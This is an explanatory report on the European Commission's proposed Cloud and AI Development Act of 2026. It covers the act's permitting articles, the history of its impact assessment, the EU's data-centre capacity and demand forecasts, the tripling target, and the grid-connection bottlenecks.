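# How the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would expand computing and data-centre capacity

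## What the Commission proposed and where the proposal stands

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a regulation called the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would speed up the building of data centres in the EU and push public bodies towards cloud services that non-EU governments cannot easily spy on or shut off. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and meet the EU's capacity needs by 2035. To become law, the proposal needs the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states, to agree on a text, and they had not done so by early December 2026.

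The Commission argues that the EU has too little computing capacity and depends on a few foreign companies for cloud and AI services. *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, places the two problems at consecutive stages of one value chain, since every cloud service needs computing capacity. They are still different problems, because an American company that builds a data centre in Finland eases the shortage without reducing the EU's dependence on foreign companies.

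### What a data centre does, and how to measure one

A data centre is a building full of servers, which are computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. It also has the equipment the servers need, including transformers, backup power, cooling and fibre links to the outside. Cloud computing means renting such machines over a network, on demand. Some customers rent bare virtual computers and install everything themselves. Others rent a platform with tools for building and running their own applications, or use finished software such as a video-conferencing program. All of these services run on servers in data centres, which need electricity.

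AI adds to the demand for computing both when models are trained and when they are used. To train a large model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its billions of internal numbers after each batch, usually on thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and running the model means calculating an answer to each request. Running takes less computing than training, as the European Parliamentary Research Service points out, and a small language model can run on an ordinary computer. But a developer trains each version once, while users may send it millions of requests a day, so running a popular model can use more computing in total than training it. A model that works through a long chain of steps before answering uses even more computing.

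The distinction between training a model and using it affects where data centres can go. A developer can train a model wherever power is cheap, because nobody is waiting for each step, but users do wait for a model's answers. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 1,000 kilometres away adds a round-trip delay of roughly 10 milliseconds, and one across the Atlantic adds 60 or more. The Commission relies on this point when it argues that the EU needs its own capacity, notably for "low-latency" uses, which cannot tolerate delay. The argument is a good one for a factory robot, but 60 milliseconds hardly matter for a chatbot, so the case for running it on a server in Europe has to rest on something else, such as law, security or investment.

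Developers and grid companies describe the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) of IT load, the electrical power that its computing equipment can draw. The unit is convenient because sites often run short of power, but it does not measure how much computing the equipment can do or how heavily it is used. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so an operator who replaces the servers in a 100 MW data centre gets more computing from the same power. Tripling the EU's megawatts would therefore probably more than triple its computing power.

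Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, covers the rest of the building. It is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses:

PUE = total energy ÷ energy for computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity a data centre used reached the servers. A data centre with 100 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.2 needs about 120 MW from the grid at full load. If its equipment runs at 70% of its maximum on average, the servers use 100 MW × 0.7 × 8,760 hours, or about 613 gigawatt-hours (GWh), over a year, and the whole site uses 1.2 times that, about 736 GWh. With a PUE of 1.5, the same computing would take about 920 GWh. PUE does not measure where the electricity comes from or whether the servers are doing anything useful, and an operator can sometimes lower PUE by evaporating more water for cooling.

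### The parts of the proposal

After two opening articles on subject matter and definitions, the substance of the proposal falls into three parts.

| Part | Articles | Main measures | Effect on capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and deployment | 3 to 9 | Joint research initiatives, national cloud and AI strategies, public computing time for selected AI projects | Mostly indirect |
| Data-centre capacity | 10 to 15 | Acceleration zones, single information points, faster permits, strategic projects, monitoring | Direct |
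| Sovereignty, procurement and public-sector sharing | 16 to 44 | Four assurance levels for cloud services, buying rules for public bodies, shared public servers, open-source software | Indirect, through demand and better use of existing machines |

Six of the proposal's 44 articles deal directly with getting data centres built. Under Article 10, member states would designate acceleration zones, where data centres would get faster permits and planned energy supply. Article 11 sets the conditions inside these zones. Article 12 would give developers a single information point, a national office that helps with a project's authorisations, and Article 13 covers the permits. Under Article 14, the Commission could designate individual data centres as strategic projects, for example if they are unusually innovative or sustainable, or would spread capacity more evenly across the EU. Article 15 would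 have the Commission track supply, demand and the gap between them.

These six articles are meant to make building data centres easier for developers who already want to, but they don't require anyone to build one. The Commission's staffing request is consistent with this. It asks for 25 full-time posts for the entire regulation, 15 of them filled by existing staff.

The other two parts would do less for capacity than their titles might suggest. Article 9 covers how time on existing public AI computers is allocated. The EuroCloud Federation in Articles 34 to 36 would let public bodies in different countries share idle servers and data-centre space, which could make better use of existing capacity but would not add any. The effect of the procurement rules is less certain. If public bodies had to buy more from European providers, those providers would have more reason to invest in new data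 centres, but some foreign companies might respond by investing elsewhere.

The Commission had already proposed faster permits for industry in another bill, the Industrial Accelerator Act, but that bill covers only manufacturing. The Commission left data centres out because, it said, they have specific needs, and it wrote Articles 10 to 15 of the Cloud and AI Development Act to cover them. The Act is part of a wider package on technological sovereignty, which includes a revision of the EU's Chips Act on semiconductors.

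### From the Draghi report to the text of June 2026

The idea came from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended a cloud and AI development act. He argued that firms need computing and AI to digitalise, and that digitalisation would drive long-term growth and raise living standards. Later that year, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was given the task of drafting the Act, according to an earlier parliamentary briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2025).

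In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which covered computing infrastructure, data, skills, AI development and adoption, and simpler regulation. The plan relied on AI factories and gigafactories, which are publicly backed centres that give companies and researchers access to AI supercomputers. The Act was to add ordinary cloud and data-centre capacity so that AI could spread through the rest of the economy.

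A public consultation ran from the same month until July and drew 436 responses, made up of 243 answers to a questionnaire and 193 replies to a call for evidence. The Commission also held more than 100 bilateral meetings and hired a consortium led by the consultancy Technopolis Group, which carried out over 60 interviews and collected more than 250 survey replies. The Council's working party on telecommunications, where national governments are represented, had the future Act on its agenda for 30 September 2025. The discussion note for that meeting, the Council of the EU's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2025), described the Act as expected to become a central instrument of EU digital policy.

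The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then held up the draft inside the Commission by twice rejecting its impact assessment. Commission staff write an impact assessment before the Commission proposes a major law, setting out the problem, the options and their costs and benefits, and the Board checks its quality. The Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains all three of its opinions.

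In its first negative opinion, which followed a meeting on 14 January 2026, the Board found that the staff had not established why the EU has too little cloud capacity or why European providers had lost market share. It asked for evidence from actual investment decisions and called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". It also asked how small European providers would reach much lower PUE values, and how EU-funded research would outdo the efforts of the hyperscalers, the very large cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

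The staff submitted a second version on 25 February. The Board rejected it too, because the main measures were still too vague to assess, the costs of switching providers were missing and the benefits looked too high. The staff had admitted that some of their assumptions were arbitrary, and the Board observed that these appeared to drive the results. A second opinion is usually final, and the department can then only seek political guidance on whether to proceed. By 23 March, the trade association techUK was reporting a delay to 27 May in its *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026).

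The Board received a third version on 30 April and gave it a positive opinion on 8 May, but asked for a better explanation of the non-price criteria for public purchasing and the open-source measures, including how these fitted with the sovereignty rules. It also asked for a fuller count of migration costs. The Commission adopted the proposal on 3 June.

By then, the Board's main objections no longer concerned data centres. A positive opinion clears an impact assessment for use but does not certify each number in it, so this shift should not be read as approval of the capacity figures. The January question about root causes remains the important one for Articles 10 to 15. Faster permits will bring in more data centres only to the extent that slow permits are keeping investors away. If the real obstacle is the price of electricity or a lack of customers, faster permits will do much less.

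### Why the proposal has two legal bases

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to. The Commission bases the proposal on two provisions of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones, known as harmonisation, to improve the internal market. Article 173(3) allows it to support member states' efforts to make their industry competitive, but expressly excludes harmonising their laws.

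Under Article 173(3) alone, the EU could run research programmes and coordinate national strategies, but it could not impose a common permit procedure on national authorities. The rules on zones and permits therefore need Article 114. The research initiatives fit more naturally under Article 173(3) because they support industry without changing national law. The Commission bases the regulation as a whole on both provisions.

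Article 114 also has limits. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, holding that differences between national rules are not enough to justify a measure, which must genuinely serve the internal market. The Commission argues that member states diverge in how they expand capacity, set sustainability requirements and grant permits, and that common rules would prevent a race to the bottom and simplify investment. A sceptic could answer that slow permitting in one country hinders those who build there but does not restrict trade with its neighbours. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board touched on this in January when it asked for a more thorough analysis of national rules and their effect on the internal market. This objection is probably not strong enough to defeat the Act, since operators do choose between member states and sell cloud services across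 borders, but governments could use it to contest particular permit rules they dislike.

The Commission chose a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state, over a directive, which national parliaments would first have to write into their own law. Direct application would save less time than it might, because governments would still have to draw up the zones, open the information points and, within a year of the regulation's entry into force, adopt national cloud and AI strategies.

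### Parliament, the Council and the timetable

The Act goes through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to Parliament's official summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. In Parliament, a member of the lead committee, called the rapporteur, drafts amendments, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate over them. In the Council, officials from the member states go through the text in meetings chaired by the country that holds the six-month presidency. Ministers can then settle the Council's position by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually work out a compromise in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then vote on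 the result.

In July 2026 the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group in Parliament, made the Italian member Nicola Zingaretti their shadow rapporteur, according to Magenta's *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* (2026). Public feedback on the proposal was open until 30 August, the German internet industry association eco reported in its *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*. On 11 November Parliament presented a report on the Act, which Euronews covered under the headline *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* ("The EU wants more sovereignty in the cloud and AI", 2026). The members behind the report want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its technology industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

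Ireland has held the Council presidency since July. In the opinion article *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, Wade (2026) argues that the country is guiding the law towards the firms on which Europe should depend less. Wade writes that thousands of people marched in Dublin in early November to demand a halt to new large data centres, days before EU leaders met there with AI sovereignty high on the agenda. The presidency has influence because it sets the agenda and drafts compromise texts, but it cannot pass a text without a qualified majority. Ireland's term ends on 31 December, when Lithuania takes over, followed by Greece in July 2027.

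Both legal bases also require the legislators to consult the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups. In *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the committee welcomed the proposal's objective but asked for its financing to be "secured rather than assumed", with protected money in the EU's next long-term budget. The European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, is also preparing an opinion, and its member René Jansen has led its *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*.

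Earlier laws give a rough idea of how long the rest could take. The first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act a little over three years. At those speeds, the Cloud and AI Development Act would enter into force between January 2028 and September 2029 and apply one year later, between early 2029 and autumn 2030. The Commission aims to triple capacity within five to seven years, which, counted from the proposal, means between mid-2031 and mid-2033. Even on the faster schedule, close to half of that period would pass before the new rules applied to any permit. On the slower one, developers might have less than a year to use the rules before mid-2031. In the meantime, governments could prepare their zones, and developers will continue building under existing national law.

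## How much capacity the EU has and how much it needs

According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), data centres in the EU had about 12.4 gigawatts (GW) of IT load in 2025, and customers wanted almost 3 GW more. Without a change in policy, this gap would grow to about 9 GW in 2030 and 19 GW in 2036. The Commission proposed Articles 10 to 15 to address it. The figures come from a consortium led by Technopolis Group, whose research has been public since 11 August 2026 as the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026).

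The estimate of installed capacity is reasonably reliable for the part of the market it covers. The estimated shortfall is much less certain, because nobody can observe computing that customers would have bought but didn't.

### How the consortium counted

Because no regulator keeps an EU-wide record of the IT load at each data centre, the consortium started from Data Centre Map, a commercial directory, and added sites from its own survey and publicly known hyperscaler sites. Hyperscalers had 5.0 GW at their own sites. Telecoms companies, cloud providers and colocation operators, which rent out space for other firms' servers, had the other 7.4 GW. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland together had 65% of the total.

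The count leaves out data centres that companies run for their own use. It also leaves out the public sector, which would bring the total to 13.9 GW, according to the annexes to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

The consortium estimated 2025 demand at 15.3 GW, based on the share of turnover that companies spend on IT, the share of that spending that goes on data centres, and how fast both are growing. But IT budgets cover servers on a company's own premises as well as rented ones. If the demand figure includes on-premises servers and the supply figure omits them, part of the 3 GW gap is only a difference in coverage. The choice of which sites to count matters a lot, since public-sector sites alone come to 1.5 GW. Some of the remaining gap is presumably European computing that runs on servers abroad.

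### The projections to 2036

The consortium drew up three scenarios for capacity and three for demand. Commission staff then set low against low, central against central and high against high (all figures in GW):

| Scenario | Capacity 2030 | Demand 2030 | Gap 2030 | Capacity 2036 | Demand 2036 | Gap 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 24 | 31 | 7 | 31 | 43 | 12 |
| Central | 28 | 37 | 9 | 42.5 | 61.5 | 19 |
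| High | 33 | 40 | 7 | 60 | 83 | 23 |

The staff put the gap in 2030 at over 13 GW in the high scenario, but their own figures for demand and capacity give a gap of 7 GW.

The Commission wants capacity to meet the EU's needs by 2035, but its staff give no demand figure for that year. If demand grows at a steady rate between the central figures for 2030 and 2036, it reaches 56 or 57 GW in 2035. The central figure for capacity that year is 40.5 GW, which leaves a gap of about 16 GW.

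To project capacity, the consortium assumed that every data centre under construction would be running by 2026, and it spread planned ones evenly over the years to 2030. It also limited data centres to 10% of each region's electricity generation in the low scenario and 20% in the central scenario, but set no limit in the high scenario. In the central scenario, capacity grows by 17.7% a year until 2030, then slows to 7.1% a year as sites with enough power and land become harder to find.

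The central scenario uses a rather optimistic estimate of supply. The consortium's telephone survey of 100 companies with 280 data centres found average growth of about 13% a year. At that rate, the EU would have 23 GW in 2030, and the gap would be 14 GW instead of 9 GW. The European Commission also expects 25% to 30% of announced projects to face significant delays or shrink.

In the central demand scenario, companies' spending on data centres grows by 14% a year until 2030, in line with the recent past. Demand in gigawatts grows by 19.3% a year over the same period, but the annexes give no formula for deriving one rate from the other. One would expect demand in gigawatts to grow more slowly than spending, since rents have risen and AI equipment costs far more per site than ordinary servers.

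The staff's conclusion that there will be a gap in every scenario depends on how they paired the demand and capacity scenarios. If demand followed the low scenario and capacity the central one, demand in 2036 would be 43 GW and capacity 42.5 GW, which would almost close the gap. Pairing low demand with low capacity makes some sense, because investors build less when they expect fewer customers. But in the low scenario, capacity is held back mainly by a lack of electricity, while demand is low because companies are cautious with their IT budgets, so either could happen without the other.

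### Other forecasts, and the United States and China

Other forecasts differ considerably from the consortium's, partly because they measure different things. In 2024 the property firm Savills forecast 13.1 GW of capacity in Europe by 2027. The consortium forecasts 17.9 GW in that year for the EU alone. The European Commission calls forecasts like Savills's "slightly less ambitious", although the consortium's figure is 37% higher.

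Estimates of demand agree more closely. The staff cite literature that puts European demand at around 35 GW in 2030, while the consortium puts EU demand at 37 GW. Market reports on Europe usually include the United Kingdom, so the consortium's estimate for the EU alone is again on the high side. The consultancy McKinsey expects global demand to grow by between 19% and 27% a year, which would put EU growth at the bottom of the range.

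The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* forecasts that European data centres will use about 70% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, or roughly 9% more each year. This is more cautious than the consortium's central scenario, in which EU capacity grows by 126% in five years. The two forecasts are compatible only if much of the new capacity stands idle or opens late in the decade.

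The EU has about 20% of the world's installed data-centre capacity and the United States has 42%, though their economies are of similar size. These shares imply about 26 GW in the United States, or 7.7 MW per 100,000 people, compared with 2.75 MW in the EU. For 2022, the European Commission also cites 12 MW per 100,000 people in the United States and 1 MW in the EU. Those figures must have been counted differently, because otherwise US capacity per person would have fallen by more than a third in three years while the EU's nearly tripled.

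Electricity use allows a comparison that includes China. The Agency estimates that in 2024 data centres used about 180 terawatt-hours in the United States, 100 in China and a little over 60 in Europe. It expects these figures to rise by about 240, 175 and 45 terawatt-hours respectively by 2030. The Commission's staff seem to have mistaken the American and Chinese increases for totals. They report American use rising from 180 to 240 terawatt-hours, but the Agency's forecast is for about 420. The mistake understates the growth expected in the EU's competitors.

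The staff are also inconsistent about how the EU's share of global capacity would change. They compare the consortium's 28 GW with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 122 GW worldwide in 2030, and find that the EU's share would rise from 20% to 23% without any new policy. Elsewhere they write that North America and Asia-Pacific would expand faster than the EU and increase their shares. It seems unlikely that all three could gain share, since the remaining regions are small.

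### Tripling what, and by when?

The European Commission first set the goal of tripling capacity in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, to be met in five to seven years, between April 2030 and April 2032. The proposal it presented in June 2026 gives the same five to seven years. If that period starts from the proposal, the deadline is 14 months later. The impact assessment and the proposal's financial statement both give 2030 instead. In the impact assessment, tripling is an intermediate objective towards meeting the EU's needs in 2035.

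The capacity that tripling would produce also depends on the starting year. Three times the capacity of 2025 is 37.3 GW, almost exactly the central forecast of demand in 2030. Three times the 15.1 GW that the consortium expects for 2026 is 45.4 GW.

The yearly growth that it takes to triple capacity in *n* years is:

growth = 3^(1/n) − 1

Tripling capacity would require growth of 31.6% a year over four years, 24.6% over five or 17.0% over seven. The EU's exact past growth rate is unknown because Data Centre Map has a launch year for only about a third of its sites. For Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, the consortium gives 13.8% a year between 2018 and 2024. From 2018 to 2023, capacity grew by 17% a year in the five largest European markets (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) and by 23% a year in secondary European markets, which started from a smaller base.

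To triple in seven years, capacity across the whole EU would have to grow as fast as it did in the big hubs. Tripling in five years would take about the 25% annual growth that Northern Virginia, an American data-centre region, achieved between 2014 and 2021. Tripling in four years would take faster growth than any of these markets achieved.

The consortium's yearly figures also indicate how much the Commission expects its measures to achieve. Without new policy, capacity would pass 37.3 GW, triple the 2025 level, in 2034 and reach 42.5 GW in 2036. Under the Commission's preferred option, with national fast-track areas and help with permits, it would pass 37.3 GW three years sooner, in 2031, and reach 60 GW in 2036. Even under that option, the staff project only 33.2 GW in 2030, which is 2.7 times the 2025 capacity and short of the 2030 target.

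With the preferred option, capacity in 2035 would be 56 GW, roughly equal to demand. The consortium based this figure on an assigned growth rate, not on an estimate of what faster permits would do. It gave each policy option a rate from the range between its central and high scenarios, and the preferred option got the high scenario's rate of 15% a year. That scenario assumes enough investment in the electricity grid to remove power as a constraint, but the Act does not pay for grid upgrades.

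There are two further problems with the assumed growth:

- **Timing.** Extra capacity starts to appear in 2027, although the Commission's staff expect the Act to take effect only in early 2029. If the faster growth began in 2029, capacity would triple in 2032, and in 2035 it would be about 51 GW, some 5 GW short of demand.
- **Cause.** Between 2027 and 2036, operators build about 1,260 more data centres than they would without the Act, but only about 870 data centres make use of its measures. Several hundred of the extra ones would have to come from developers who never used them.

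The Act could still have an effect, but the figures of 2031 and 60 GW are assumptions about that effect, and a cautious reader would treat them as an upper estimate.

The Commission considered making the goal binding. The preferred option in its impact assessment would have required member states to collectively reach an EU-wide capacity target, set in megawatts, by 2035, with yearly progress reports. Articles 10 to 15 include the monitoring, but a government whose country added no data centres would not appear to break them. A collective target would have been hard to enforce anyway, because private companies decide most of the building, and if the EU fell 10 GW short, it would be unclear which of the 27 governments was at fault.

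### What Article 15 would measure

*Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists the Commission's monitoring of supply and demand as one of the tools for increasing capacity, alongside the acceleration zones and strategic projects. Monitoring could replace the directory and the telephone survey with a consistent yearly data series, though it would not itself add capacity.

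The planned indicators are megawatts in each member state, computing power in FLOPs, utilisation, and the share of capacity outside the existing hubs. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up most AI computing. Chip makers rate their chips by how many they can do per second. Utilisation is the average share of the equipment's capacity in use.

The Commission needs more than megawatts because what customers get out of a data centre depends on three things:

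useful computing = IT load × calculations per watt × average use

Take a data centre with 100 MW of IT load that runs at 70% on average, and set its present output at 100:

| Case | IT load | Calculations per watt | Average use | Useful computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 100 MW | 1 | 70% | 100 |
| Chips twice as efficient | 100 MW | 2 | 70% | 200 |
| Three times the size, same chips | 300 MW | 1 | 70% | 300 |
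| Three times the size, few new customers | 300 MW | 1 | 23% | 100 |

An official who looked only at megawatts would miss the doubling in the second case and count the fourth as a complete success. The European Commission concedes that megawatts are an imperfect measure.

The other indicators also have weaknesses. A chip's rating is its maximum performance under ideal conditions, and it is much higher for the low-precision arithmetic that many AI models can use than for the high-precision arithmetic that a climate simulation needs. The Commission would have to set one precision for everybody, or the totals would mean little. Utilisation is commercially sensitive, and colocation operators often do not know what their tenants' servers are doing. They do know how much electricity each tenant draws, which might serve as a rough substitute, although an idle server still uses some power.

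Demand would be harder to monitor than supply. Counting requests for grid connections and land would exaggerate it, because large cloud companies buy land and reserve electricity without building on the sites, according to the European Commission. Rents and vacancy rates are probably better evidence, since they come from contracts that customers have signed.

### Is the shortage real?

There is fairly good evidence that Europe is short of data-centre capacity today. Vacancy in its main data-centre markets has fallen to a record low of 7.4%, and the average asking price for a small colocation lease of 100 kilowatts has risen by 51% since 2022. Analysts expected customers to take up 854 MW of capacity in Europe in 2025, which would make it the third year in a row that take-up exceeded the capacity operators added. Customers increasingly sign leases before a building is finished. Mistral AI,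 the French model developer, has warned that a lack of data centres could become an obstacle to developing and using AI in Europe.

In the Commission's consultation, 80% of operators planned to expand in the EU, which suggests that they also believe in the demand. However, 87% named slow and complex permitting as an obstacle, and 83% named limited access to energy.

This evidence mostly concerns the busiest markets, though. A company that cannot find space in Frankfurt may find it in Warsaw or Madrid, unless it needs to be in Frankfurt. Prices may also have risen because construction, electricity and borrowing became more expensive. And a tight market in 2025 is weak evidence that the EU will need 37 GW in 2030 or 61.5 GW in 2036.

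The later figures depend heavily on AI. The consortium estimated that 12% of EU capacity in 2025 was "AI-ready", meaning that it had the power supply and cooling for dense racks of AI chips. In the central scenario, this share reaches 64% by 2036. AI-ready capacity would then grow from 1.5 GW to about 27 GW, which is about 85% of the total increase in capacity. The consortium also gave lower and higher estimates of the 2036 share, 35% and 85%. Combined with the low and high capacity scenarios, these give a range of 11 to 51 GW of AI-ready capacity.

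The range is so wide because computing demand is hard to predict ten years ahead. According to the impact assessment, only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI, so use could grow a lot, but it may not. More efficient chips could reduce the power needed for each task, or make computing so cheap that people use much more of it. Demand could also exceed the consortium's estimates, which date from 2025, if AI systems that work on a task for hours become widespread.

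Another objection is that many of the people who supplied or checked the assumptions would gain from faster permits. The AI-readiness figures and part of the growth estimates come from the survey of data-centre operators. The European Data Centre Association, which represents the operators, also refers to Europe's growing need for computing in its statement welcoming the proposal (EUDCA, 2026). The Commission was right to ask operators, because they know their own order books best, but they have little reason to tell it that Europe will soon have enough data centres. Some of the citizens who answered the consultation rejected expansion altogether and asked for binding limits on the resources that AI consumes.

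The Regulatory Scrutiny Board raised a similar problem in January 2026, when it asked for modelling that outsiders could verify and a sensitivity analysis of "the most impactful variables behind the projections". The staff replied that they had improved the explanation of their sensitivity analysis and left most of the assumptions as they were. In support, they cited interviews, the telephone survey and a final workshop, where participants had confirmed all the assumptions except a couple, including those on PUE and the effort needed for authorisations. This shows that people in the sector found the assumptions plausible, but it does not make the model any easier to verify.

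In response to the Board's question about root causes, the staff rewrote their account of the market. They now attribute the shortage partly to the small scale of European providers, and partly to slow permits, scarce land, limited grid access and a lack of capital. In its second opinion, the Board complained that arbitrary assumptions were driving the results, and cited market shares, risk parameters and the extra cost of sovereign services as examples. It neither criticised nor endorsed the demand forecast specifically.

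The harm from a wrong forecast depends on how governments use it. Faster permitting would do little harm if the demand failed to appear, because developers wouldn't apply for permits. Choosing acceleration zones is riskier, because governments would have to set aside land and grid capacity years in advance, and other industries and housing may need both.

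## Securing electricity and a grid connection

A developer with land and every building permit still cannot sell computing capacity until a grid operator connects the site. In Europe's busiest data-centre markets, this step takes longer than any other. Under the Act, governments would work out how much electricity their acceleration zones need and tell the grid operators, but developers would not gain a right to a connection by a certain date. The Commission relies on other laws and guidance to speed up connections, much of which was unfinished in December 2026.

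### From application to power

Suppose the 100 MW data centre from the earlier examples is built on former industrial land. With a PUE of 1.2, it draws 120 MW at full load, so the developer applies to a grid operator for 120 MW at that site from a certain year. Developers of the largest sites apply to the company that runs the high-voltage transmission network, and those of smaller sites apply to a local distribution company. Local networks also connect over 250 million households, most industrial customers and more than 70% of renewables, according to *Unwrapping the Grids Package Guidance on Grid Connection* (2026), a paper from DSO Entity, the association of EU distribution companies.

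The application then joins a queue, which operators have traditionally worked through in order of arrival. When its turn comes, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network and simulate the most difficult hours of the year. They check that all lines and transformers would stay within their limits even if one of them failed. If they would, the site needs little more than a cable and a substation. If not, the operator first has to reinforce the network with bigger transformers or a new line that may be far from the site. The operator can test the connection and switch on the power (energisation) only after this work is finished.

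Since 2024, EU law has given operators three months to tell an applicant how they are handling a request. They can meet that deadline and still offer a connection ten years away. The European Commission attributes the long waits to congested grids, and gives these figures:

| Market | Usual wait | Power for a request filed in January 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, Spain | 3 to 5 years | 2032 to 2034 |
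| Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris, Dublin | 7 to 10 years | 2036 to 2039 |
| Worst cases | up to 13 years | 2042 |

The Act could apply from about January 2029 at the earliest. A developer in Frankfurt who first requested power then would be too late for the Commission's 2035 goal, no matter how quickly the city issued permits. In the big hubs, almost all the capacity that opens by 2035 will come from projects that are already in the grid queue or will join it very soon.

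Builders can usually finish a data centre in two or three years, because it stands on one plot with one owner. A transmission line crosses the land of hundreds of owners and the territory of many local authorities. Transmission projects take around ten years, and permits account for more than half of that time, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on grid package* (2026). Equipment is also scarce, and the International Energy Agency found in 2025 that buyers were waiting up to four years for large transformers. Grid operators normally start planning a reinforcement only after a customer has requested the power, so the grid work also starts later than the data-centre project.

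Developers can get around the wait by taking over an old industrial site that still has a grid connection or by generating their own electricity. Reusing an old site is much quicker, but the European Commission warns that its connection can be too small for a large project. If the former factory in the example had a 40 MW connection, the developer could open with about 33 MW of IT load and add the other two-thirds after the reinforcement. Some operators are considering generating electricity with gas turbines, which would sharply increase the operators' direct emissions. Today, those emissions come mostly from testing diesel backup generators.

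### What Article 10(2) would require

To address the late start, the Commission proposes giving grid operators earlier warning. Under Article 10(2), each government would analyse the energy needs of its current and future acceleration zones and the effect on greenhouse gas emissions, and identify the energy infrastructure that the data centres there require. It would do this by the time it designates a zone and repeat it at least every three years. It would also have to ensure that grid operators take "due account" of the analysis in their network development plans, which set out their investments for the coming years. Article 10(4) would involve the operators in choosing zones from the beginning.

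Consulting the grid operator first could help a government considerably in choosing where to put its zones, because the operator knows which substations have spare capacity, which a planning ministry often does not. The government could then put zones next to a closed power station or steelworks, where high-capacity lines already exist, and many data centres there might need no new transmission line.

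Where a zone does need a new line, the analysis would come too late for the line to open by 2035. Zones would have to be designated within six months of the Act's entry into force. If the Act takes as long to pass as earlier laws did, that deadline would fall between mid-2028 and early 2030. Transmission operators renew their ten-year plans at least every two years, so a zone might enter a plan between 2028 and 2032. A line that then took the usual ten years would open between 2038 and 2042.

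The obligation is also weaker than it first appears. Governments would carry out the analysis "where appropriate to facilitate the development of acceleration zones", so a reluctant government could decide to skip it. The European Commission writes in recital 38 that member states should prepare an analysis for each zone, but recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. Operators would have to take "due account" of the analysis, but one that considered it and gave good reasons for building nothing would probably have complied.

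The accuracy of the forecast matters more than the legal wording. A ministry would have to predict how many data centres will come to a zone, how large they will be and how intensively they will run, and much of its information would come from developers. The energy blogger paczyzak points out that in Poland, Italy, Denmark and Finland, data-centre projects have applied for more grid capacity than the entire country uses at its peak. Nobody expects all of these projects to go ahead, because developers apply in several places for the same project or reserve capacity in the hope of selling the site. A ministry would therefore plan for far too much capacity if it added up the applications, but would again plan too late if it counted only signed contracts.

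### Who pays if the data centres never come

Anticipatory investment means building grid capacity before customers have committed to using it. Under Article 10(2), grid operators should consider it for the zones. A data centre takes three years to build and a power line takes ten, and anticipatory investment is the only way to close that gap. But the Act contains no rule on who bears the loss if the demand forecast is wrong.

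Suppose, using invented figures, that a grid operator spends €200 million on lines and a substation for a zone meant for three sites like the example, and that paying this off takes 7% of the sum a year, or €14 million. Three sites would use about 2.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, so a charge of €6.34 per megawatt-hour would cover the cost. If only one site arrives and pays the same charge, it contributes €4.7 million a year. The other €9.3 million has to come from the remaining network customers, or from the operator's shareholders if the regulator refuses to let the operator pass the cost on.

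The Commission mostly puts this risk on network customers. Its separate bill on electricity costs, presented in July 2026 as the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Commission, 2026), would require network charges to reflect operators' costs, including anticipatory investment, as long as an efficient operator would have had similar costs. This makes sense for operators, since no company would build early if it had to bear the cost of every wrong forecast. The European Commission's *Guidance on Anticipatory Investments* advises on planning, scrutiny by regulators and the recognition of costs, with the aim of keeping bills affordable. The guidance is not binding, and governments and regulators are only "invited to consider" it (European Commission, 2025).

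Waiting to expand the grid can also raise costs, because an operator who reinforces a line twice usually pays more than one who builds it large enough the first time. If data centres leave some of the new capacity idle, factories, heat pumps and car chargers may use it. The risk of unused capacity is therefore small near a growing city but large in a remote zone that a government chose mainly to spread data centres around the country. Regulators can reduce this risk further by asking developers for deposits, or for a minimum yearly payment whether or not they use the power. The Act would neither require nor forbid such payments.

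### No deadline for the connection

The Commission proposes a 12-month limit on permitting for data centres in acceleration zones, but no limit on how long a grid operator can take to connect them. It also proposes an aggregated baseline permit for each zone, issued in advance to cover the approvals that data centres there commonly need. Recital 41 excludes grid connection permits from the baseline permit, but Article 13 excludes only "installation-specific permits". A developer could argue that the baseline permit should cover a substation shared by the whole zone, because it is not specific to any installation. The recital would count against this argument, and Parliament and the Council could avoid the dispute by specifying in Article 13 whether the baseline permit covers shared grid connections.

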